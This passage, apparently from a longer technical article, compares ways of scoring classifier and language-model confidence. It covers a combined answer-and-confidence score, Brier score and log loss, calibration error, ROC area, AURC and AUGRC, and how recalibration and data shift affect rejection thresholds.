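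Recalibration may improve a poorly scoring signal, which is worth checking before replacing it. On the trivia questions, Ministral-3-8B's sequence probabilities score 0.471, about as badly as constant certainty. Their average calibration gap is 0.306, which implies a miscalibration of at least 0.094 and a discrimination of at least 0.040. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the score to about 0.377 or less. The probability of "True" scores 0.347 without any correction, so it is probably still the better choice for this model.

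When e makes up most of the score, the answers need to improve, because even perfect confidences can't bring the score below e. The first errors to correct are those stated with high confidence, because turning a wrong answer into a right one with the same confidence c lowers its penalty from 1 + c² to (1 − c)², a reduction of 2c. In the example with 100 answers, correcting the five errors stated at 0.95 would lower the score by 0.095, while correcting five of those stated at 0.60 would lower it by 0.060.

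## Scoring the full predictive distribution instead

A classifier usually computes a probability for every class and then answers with the most probable class. The combined score uses only the answer and its probability. An evaluator who has all the probabilities (the predictive distribution q) can score them directly with a multiclass Brier score or log loss.

Let q_y be the probability that the system gave to the true class. The multiclass Brier score adds up the squared errors over all classes:

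(1 − q_y)² + the sum of q_j² over every other class j.

The multiclass log loss is −ln q_y. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) divides the Brier score by the number of classes, which doesn't change how systems rank on one dataset.

Suppose a program sorts news articles into politics, business and sport. It might assign one article the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) or (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Either way, the answer is politics with a confidence of 0.6, so the combined score is the same.

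| True topic | Combined score at n = 1, either distribution | Brier, (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Brier, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Log loss, (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Log loss, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Business | 1.56 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Sport | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.04 | infinite | 1.61 |

If the article is about business, the program that gave business 0.4 does better on both full-distribution scores. The Brier score differs between the two distributions even when the article is about politics, whereas log loss depends only on the probability given to the true topic.

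### Proper for q, but not strictly

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Stating (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) instead raises the expected Brier score from 0.48 to 0.56 and the expected log loss from 0.67 to 0.95, but leaves the expected combined score at n = 1 unchanged at 0.84.

The combined score is proper for q, as shown earlier, but not strictly proper, because many distributions give the same answer and confidence. With K classes, q has K − 1 free probabilities, and the top probability fixes one of them. In a task with 100 classes, a system could misstate the other 98 without changing its score, as long as the same class still has the highest probability.

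Averaging over rejection costs can make the score sensitive to every change in confidence. But at any γ, the score does not depend on how the system divides the remaining probability among the other classes, so no choice of weight makes the combined score strictly proper for q when there are three or more classes.

Schneider and colleagues state that an average of decision losses is strictly proper if the best decision is always unique. That condition can't be enough, because if the same option is always best, the best decision is unique but the score doesn't depend on the probabilities. Strictness requires any two different distributions to lead to different decisions for some users with nonzero weight in the average.

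### The decisions behind the full-distribution scores

The multiclass Brier score and log loss meet this requirement because they cover users who ask about one class at a time. For example, suppose an editor is looking for business articles, and her loss is 1 − t for missing one and t for reading an irrelevant article. She should read an article if its probability of being about business is above t. If t = 0.3 and business is the second class, she reads the article when the program outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and skips it when the output is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

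Schneider and colleagues show that both scores add up the losses of such users over every class and every t from 0 to 1. For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every t:

- Users interested in the true class miss the article if t is at least q_y. Their total loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from q_y to 1, which is (1 − q_y)².
- Users interested in another class j read the article needlessly if t is below q_j. Their total loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to q_j, which is q_j².

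For log loss, the weight is 1/t. Users interested in the true class then lose a total of −ln q_y − (1 − q_y), and those interested in another class j lose q_j. The losses for the other classes add up to 1 − q_y, so the sum over all classes is −ln q_y.

If two distributions differ, they give at least one class different probabilities. Some users interested in that class have a t between those two probabilities, so they would act differently depending on which distribution they were given. This makes both scores strictly proper.

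An evaluator who uses these scores still chooses how to weight users, and researchers disagree about whether the usual weights are sensible. Schneider and colleagues object to the Brier score because it treats all thresholds alike, and to log loss because it gives the most weight to users with t near 0, who could read everything. Ferrer and Ramos recommend log loss as the default and describe its weight as uniform.

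For two classes, the descriptions differ because they put the costs on different scales. Schneider and colleagues make the costs of the two possible errors add up to 1, which gives log loss the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). Ferrer and Ramos set the costs to 1/t and 1/(1 − t), which gives log loss a constant weight. On their scale, the smaller cost is always between 1 and 2, and the larger has no upper limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether users with more at stake should count for more, which was also the question in choosing between n = 0 and n = 1.

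The choice between log loss and the Brier score can change how systems rank. Ferrer and Ramos simulated an overconfident two-class system and a well-calibrated one that worked on harder data. The two had the same log loss, but the overconfident system had the better Brier score.

### Two classes

With two classes, the top probability determines the other one, so the combined score accounts for the full distribution. At n = 1, it is then the Brier score on another scale, as shown earlier. Estienne and colleagues' results on SST-2 show that the two scores agree when each is divided by the naive system's score. SST-2 is a set of sentences that express a positive or negative opinion, which the language model GPT-2 classified after seeing either four examples or none.

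| GPT-2 on SST-2 | Brier score of q | Combined, n = 1 | Log loss of q | Combined, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples, original | 1.1184 | 1.1184 | 1.0733 | 1.0528 |
| Four examples, recalibrated | 0.3368 | 0.3368 | 0.4032 | 0.4350 |
| No examples, original | 0.9204 | 0.9204 | 0.9172 | 0.9162 |
| No examples, recalibrated | 0.4285 | 0.4285 | 0.4949 | 0.5272 |

The two columns on the right differ slightly, but both put the four systems in the same order.

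### Better than a naive system by one score, no better by the other

Results are easier to interpret when the system's score is divided by that of the naive system, which always outputs the overall class frequencies. A log loss of 0.6 is poor for two equally common classes, where the naive system gets 0.69, but excellent for a hundred, where it gets 4.61. A ratio above 1 means that the system does worse than the naive one, which ignores the question. Ferrer and Ramos advise recalibrating a system with such a ratio or replacing it with the naive one.

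On AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics, GPT-2's original probabilities had a log loss of 0.814 times the naive system's. By that measure, the model had clearly learned something from the articles. But its combined score at n = 0 was 1.005 times the naive system's, so on average it didn't help users who accept or reject a single answer. Estienne and colleagues conclude that the system is useless in practice for this purpose, and that scores on q don't show this.

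GPT-2's usefulness depends on n, so "useless" is too strong. At n = 1 the ratio was 0.980, and the error rate was 0.780 times the naive system's. If the four topics are equally common, GPT-2 got about 58 percent of the articles wrong, compared with 75 percent for the naive system. A user who has to accept every answer would much prefer GPT-2. But the cautious users who dominate the n = 0 score gain nothing from it, because it was often confidently wrong.

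The two kinds of score can differ this much because a full-distribution score also rewards a system for narrowing down the possibilities. For example, a classifier might always narrow 100 equally common classes to two, including the true one, and give each a probability of 0.5. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.69, which is 15 percent of the naive system's. Its combined score at n = 0 is 85 percent of the naive system's, because its answer is still wrong half the time. The classifier is very useful to someone who can test both candidates further, but not to someone who needs one answer.

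Estienne and colleagues' classification results fit this explanation. In all 18 results with more than two classes, the combined score at n = 0 was either above the naive system's level or closer to it than the log loss was. The same was true of the combined score at n = 1 when compared with the Brier score.

The choice of score can also decide which system wins. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the recalibrated versions of two neural networks had these scores:

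| | Error rate | Log loss of q | Combined, n = 0 | Brier score of q | Combined, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.317 | 0.243 | 0.554 | 0.430 | 0.465 |
| VGG19 | 0.266 | 0.248 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.394 |

ResNet20 is slightly ahead on log loss, although VGG19 makes fewer errors and is clearly ahead on both combined scores. Presumably, ResNet20 assigns more probability to the true class when its answer is wrong. A user who sees only the answer and its confidence can't benefit from that, so VGG19 is the better choice for them. ResNet20's small lead on log loss may be due to chance, but even a tie would hide VGG19's advantage for this user.

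### When to score the whole distribution

A single answer and confidence may not be enough for users who make different kinds of decisions. The business editor needs the probability of business, whichever topic the system ranks first. A user for whom some errors are worse than others may need a different answer. An evaluator who knows how serious each error is for users can build that into the combined score, but a good full distribution lets each user weigh the errors for themselves later.

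The full distribution also matters if someone will update it with new information. Suppose the program moves to an archive where business articles are twice as common relative to the other topics, while the articles within each topic stay the same. By Bayes' rule, we double the probability of business and rescale so that the total is 1:

- (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes (0.43, 0.57, 0), so the answer changes to business.
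- (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.33, 0.17), so the answer is still politics.

Someone who had kept only "politics, 0.6" couldn't tell which of these applied. A mistaken zero is especially harmful because no multiplication can raise it. If the program outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0), sport stays at zero however common sports articles become. If the article turns out to be about sport, log loss gives an infinite penalty for that zero, but the combined score gives only the same penalty as for any other wrong answer at that confidence.

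Scoring the full distribution also helps when training a classifier. Training usually adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the score. If the model gives a business article probabilities of 0.6 for politics, 0.2 for business and 0.2 for sport, log loss improves as the probability of business rises. The combined score improves as the probability of politics falls, but by the same amount whether business or sport gains, so it provides no information about which of those two was right.

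With three or more classes, the combined score also jumps when the top class changes. If politics and business are both near 0.45 and business is true, the score at n = 1 drops from 1.21 to 0.68 as business overtakes politics. A small step that stops just short of the change doesn't reveal this improvement. (With two classes, the change happens at 0.5, where right and wrong answers both score 1, so there is no jump.) A developer can train on log loss and still use the combined score to choose between the trained models. But in reinforcement learning, the model tries whole answers and receives a reward for each, so it can find the better answer without crossing the jump in small steps.

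### When to score only the answer and its confidence

If users can only accept or reject an answer, the combined score measures their losses and a score on q does not. Improving the probabilities of the third and fourth most likely classes, for example, can lower the log loss without helping these users. Estienne and colleagues therefore suggest that the combined score may be the better choice for these users even when the full distribution is available. Ferrer co-wrote both papers, and their recommendations are compatible, because Ferrer and Ramos recommend scoring the full distribution when good probabilities for all the classes are needed.

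Most language models don't state a probability for every possible answer, so an evaluator can't score their full distribution directly. An evaluator could estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the answers by meaning. But a correct answer that never appeared in the samples would have an estimated probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite. The Brier score would stay finite, but it would also depend on how often the model gave each wrong answer, which a user who sees only one answer never learns. The combined score avoids both problems.

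### When the output is itself a distribution

So far, the user has accepted or rejected a single class, but sometimes the user wants the whole distribution, for example to divide a bet among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Halving the probability of the true outcome halves the winnings and always adds ln 2 to the log loss, so log loss is a natural score for this user. The user can still reject the distribution and not bet, for a penalty of γ.

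If the user takes q at face value, the expected log loss of accepting it is

−(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_K ln q_K),

which is the *entropy* of q. Chow's rule still says to take the cheaper option, so the user should accept the distribution if its entropy is at most γ. Here γ is on the scale of log loss, where the entropy can be as high as ln K, so it can be greater than 1. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, list the same pairs of cost and threshold quantity as Estienne and colleagues: one minus the top probability when every error costs 1, and entropy when the cost is log loss.

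The distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a top probability of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. A bettor with γ = 0.8 should accept the first and reject the second.

Many systems report entropy as their measure of uncertainty even when users want a single answer, and this can lead to bad decisions. For example, the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.69, and its top answer has an error probability of 0.5. The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher entropy, 0.95, but its top answer has an error probability of only 0.4. A user who needs one topic and has a rejection cost of 0.45 on the usual scale should reject the first answer and accept the second. No threshold on entropy can produce both decisions, because the answer to accept comes from the distribution with the higher entropy.

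A user who wants to reject predictions only when the system lacks training data needs yet another quantity. A forecast of 50% heads has an entropy of 0.69 however many tosses the system has seen, so a user with γ = 0.5 would always reject it. Franc and Paplham instead score an accepted prediction by its *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Under log loss, the expected regret is the average divergence of the prediction from the distributions that remain possible given the training data. It shrinks towards zero as the system sees more tosses, so the same user would eventually accept the forecast.

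Estienne and colleagues' general formula also gives a combined score for users whose loss is the log loss. Entropy replaces the error probability 1 − c, the log loss replaces the loss of 1 for a wrong answer, and the upper limit M becomes ln K. If business is the true topic, the score at n = 1 is 1.02 for (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 1.14 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), whereas the ordinary combined score is the same for both. This version is strictly proper for q. Misstating any probability raises the expected log loss for the users who accept the reported distribution. The only distribution that no user would accept is the one with all classes equally likely, and reporting it falsely makes some users reject when accepting the true probabilities would have given them a lower expected loss.

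## Separate metrics and risk-coverage curves

Most evaluations of systems that state a confidence report accuracy next to one or two measures of the confidences, or plot how the share of errors among the remaining answers changes as a user rejects more. They use neither the combined score nor a score on the full distribution.

### Accuracy with calibration error

The average gap between confidence and accuracy quoted in earlier comparisons is usually called *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the system stated confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 for groups of 50, 30 and 20 answers, and the gaps were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40.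 The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.135.

Accuracy and ECE together don't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of 0, and so does one that gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0. If both get 30 percent of answers wrong, their combined scores at n = 1 are 0.51 and 0.30 respectively, based on the reference points given earlier.

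Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a system states 0.8 for equal numbers of history and sport answers, and gets 95 percent of the history answers and 65 percent of the sport answers right, its ECE is 0. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found a similar problem in models that predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from records and chest X-rays. One model had an overall ECE of only about 2 percentage points but was badly calibrated for individual conditions, and rejecting its least certain predictions made its performance worse on average. Giving rare conditions more weight in training more than doubled the ECE but made rejection more useful.

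### ROC area and confidence-only scores

The *area under the ROC curve*, or ROC area, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for uninformative confidences, 1 for perfect separation and 0.81 for the 100 answers above. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a system that states 0.02 for every right answer and 0.01 for every wrong one gets a 1. The ROC area also doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

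A Brier score or log loss on the confidences measures both calibration and discrimination. But it has no separate penalty for errors, so a system can improve its score by giving worse answers, as shown earlier.

None of these measures can rank systems that give different answers. The label for each confidence is whether the system's own answer was right, so two systems that answer the same questions differently have different labels. Estienne and colleagues compare this to testing two systems on different datasets, where one system may do better only because its dataset was easier.

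Suppose systems X and Y both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly with confidence 1. On the other 40, X is always wrong and states a confidence of 0, while Y gets half right and states 0.5.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ROC area | 1 | 0.875 |
| Brier score of the confidences | 0 | 0.10 |
| Combined score, n = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Combined score, n = 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

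X does at least as well as Y on every confidence measure, but no user is better off with X. A user with γ below 0.5 rejects the 40 doubtful answers from either system and has the same loss with both. A user with a higher γ accepts Y's doubtful answers and has a lower loss with Y. Y's confidences look worse only because Y gets some of the harder questions right and it is difficult to tell which ones.

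Similarly, in the trivia results, GLM-4.6V-Flash with sequence probabilities had the highest ROC area (0.924) of all 21 combinations of model and method, but got 20.9 percent of its answers wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro with stated numbers had a ROC area of only 0.780, but it made far fewer errors and had the best combined score.

The comparison is fair when the answers are identical. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* meets this condition by giving every confidence-estimation method the same candidate answers and calculating ROC areas and Brier scores before any method rejects an answer.

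### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve takes both the answers and the order of the confidences into account. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and plots the selective risk at each coverage. Here is the calculation for five answers:

| Answers accepted | Confidence of the latest | Latest answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
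| 1 | 0.9 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Wrong | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Right | 1/5 |

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that it can be calculated by averaging the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. Here the AURC is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.2)/5 = 0.09. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk for a user whose required coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

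Squaring every confidence gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. The order is the same, so AURC is still 0.09 and the ROC area is still 0.75. The combined score rises from 0.350 to 0.424 at n = 1 and from 0.483 to 0.579 at n = 0. A user with γ = 0.25 who treats the confidences as accurate accepts the first two answers before squaring and only the first after. The average cost rises from 0.15 to 0.20 because this user now looks up the second answer, which was right.

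### The fault that AUGRC repairs

AURC gives very high weight to errors among the most confident answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100 percent and falls to 50 and then 33 percent as the next two correct answers are accepted, so one error counts many times. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, not just the accepted ones. They call this the *generalized risk* and the area under its curve AUGRC. The table shows both areas for five answers with one error.

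| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.457 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.02 |

Each step up the order adds 0.04 to AUGRC, but it adds between 0.05 and 0.20 to AURC. AUGRC also follows directly from the error rate e and the ROC area:

AUGRC = (1 − ROC area) × e(1 − e) + e²/2.

AUGRC therefore always improves if either the accuracy or the ROC area rises while the other stays the same. AURC doesn't have this property. Suppose systems F and G each give 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident. F's errors are in positions 1, 19 and 20, and G's are in positions 11 to 14. F is more accurate (85 percent against 80) and has the higher ROC area (0.67 against 0.63), but its AURC is worse, at 0.188 against 0.108. F has the better AUGRC, at 0.054 against 0.080.

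Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The method with the lower accuracy and the poorer ranking had the better AURC, largely because the other method made a few of its 446 errors with high confidence. Many of the photographs behind those confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify labeling mistakes. When they ranked 13 confidence methods on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

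Generalized risk is selective risk times coverage, the first term of the average cost given earlier. It omits the second term, γ × (1 − coverage), so AUGRC suits a user who fixes in advance how many answers to reject, such as a clinic whose doctors can review 30 percent of cases. A user with a known γ would instead accept more answers from a better system.

Tied confidences can distort AURC, because its value depends on how the program orders the ties. When GLM-4.6V-Flash judged its own MMLU answers "True" or "False", the published error rate was 0.264, the ROC area 0.502 and the AURC 0.544. Without ties, that error rate and ROC area allow an AURC of at most about 0.41. The program probably ranked wrong answers ahead of right ones that had the same confidence. Averaging over the possible orders avoids this problem.

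### What recalibration does to each score

Estienne and colleagues object to AURC because it doesn't reward confidences that users can read as probabilities. Their results for the image classifier VGG19 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the trivia questions illustrate the objection. (The combined scores for VGG19 are again shares of the naive system's.)

| | ECE | AURC | Combined, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
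| VGG19, CIFAR-10, original | 0.050 | 0.0075 | 0.312 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.0081 | 0.180 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100, original | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.970 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100, recalibrated | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.501 |
| Gemini, sequence probability | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.272 |
| Gemini, stated number | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.462 |

On CIFAR-100, the original VGG19 was hardly better than the naive system for the cautious users who dominate the n = 0 score. Recalibration halved their losses but made AURC slightly worse.

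AURC changed because this recalibration could change some answers and reorder others. With three or more classes, even temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all the probabilities by one fitted amount, can change how items rank by top probability. For example, an item with probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) ranks above one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Squaring the probabilities and rescaling each set to total 1 gives top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82, which reverses the order. Such changes are usually small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also reports that temperature scaling improves calibration but not ranking.

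The two Gemini methods tie on AURC because the stated numbers came with slightly fewer errors, while the sequence probabilities were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. AUGRC, calculated from the published error rates and ROC areas, is also close, at 0.0185 for sequence probabilities and 0.0200 for stated numbers. At n = 0, however, the stated numbers score much worse because some wrong answers had very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with AURCs of 0.015 and 0.016 despite the large gap at n = 0 reported earlier.

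### The case for ranking alone

A user can ignore the numerical values of the confidences and choose a threshold by trying several on answers already marked right or wrong. This requires only the order of the true error probabilities, because the best rule that Franc and colleagues derived only compares them with a threshold. After the five confidences above were squared, such a user would lower the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.56 and make the same decisions.

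Setting a threshold this way works well when the marked answers resemble the new ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split datasets in half at random, chose thresholds on one half to reach a target abstention rate, and applied them to the other. In every setting, the abstention rate missed the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

Calibration also takes little data to repair. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested small language models that state the probability that another model's answer is right. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 marked answers from the new task lowered the average Brier score from 0.41 to about 0.24, and made the score worse in only 9 percent of cases. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no strictly increasing correction of the confidences can change the ROC area or the risk-coverage curve. A developer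 who plans to recalibrate could therefore be wrong to reject a system for its poor original calibration.

Estienne and colleagues concede that their scores may not suit users who set thresholds empirically and don't need interpretable confidences. However, a developer who plans to recalibrate can still use the combined score by calculating it after recalibration. A service with many users would need a separate threshold for each rejection cost, but it could use one set of calibrated confidences for all its users.

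### When a threshold fails on new data

The case for ranking alone is weaker if the data changes after someone sets the threshold. The table gives the intended limit on the error rate among accepted outputs and the actual error rate when the threshold was used on other data. The first three rows are from *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B on school science questions. The last two are from *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), where the output is the opening part of a worked solution and any mistake in it counts as an error.

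| Threshold set on | Used on | Limit | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | Prompt asking for reasoning steps | 10% | 20.3% |
| Standard prompt | Formally worded prompt | 10% | 7.8% |
| Easy questions | Hard questions, as judged by another model | 10% | 23.3% |
| Arithmetic | Word problems (GSM8K) | 5% | 14.8% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Arithmetic | 5% | 5.1% |

A new prompt can change the confidences even if the questions stay the same. Resetting the threshold for the reasoning prompt brought the error rate down to 6.7 percent, but coverage fell from 67 to 36 percent. The mix of questions also matters. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10 percent limit in 47 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when the mix was unchanged.

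Thresholds can also become too strict. With a threshold set on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29 percent of the science questions, compared with 70 percent with a threshold set on 500 science questions. Two other models answered none. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the frames given to the model from 18 to 6 left the error rate at about 9 percent but lowered coverage from 64 to 54 percent.

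Some thresholds carry over to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual texts and found that the error rates on another were broadly in line with the targets. But similar accuracy on the old and new data doesn't guarantee that a threshold will carry over. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a system states a confidence of 0.25 for half its answers and 0.75 for the rest. On the old data, these confidences match how often the answers are correct. On the new data the two frequencies are swapped, so accuracy is still 50 percent, but the answers given 0.75 are correct only 25 percent of the time.

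Calibrated confidences fail on new data for the same reasons. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling fitted on one task worsened the Brier score on another in 34 percent of cases. Temperature scaling, which fits one number instead of two, did so in 13 percent. Whichever approach a user takes, the dependable remedy is to mark some answers from the new data.

AURC and AUGRC average over all thresholds on the new data, so they can stay good even when the threshold in use has become far too lenient. The combined score uses the confidences as stated, so it gets worse when they become misleading. If a user has a fixed threshold, the evaluator should apply it unchanged to the new data and report coverage and selective risk.

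### What to report beside the combined score

Evaluators should report the error rate with every combined score, along with a second combined score calculated after recalibration on separate answers, to show what to fix first. ECE is a useful check on calibration if the evaluator states the bins and also reports it by subject or type of question, because overconfidence in one group can otherwise cancel underconfidence in another.

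ROC area is best used only to compare confidence methods on identical answers. For users who will set their own thresholds, AUGRC is a better summary than AURC, and the full risk-coverage curve is better still. A clinic that can review 30 percent of cases, for example, needs the error rate at 70 percent coverage, which the curve shows, rather than an average over coverages it will never use.
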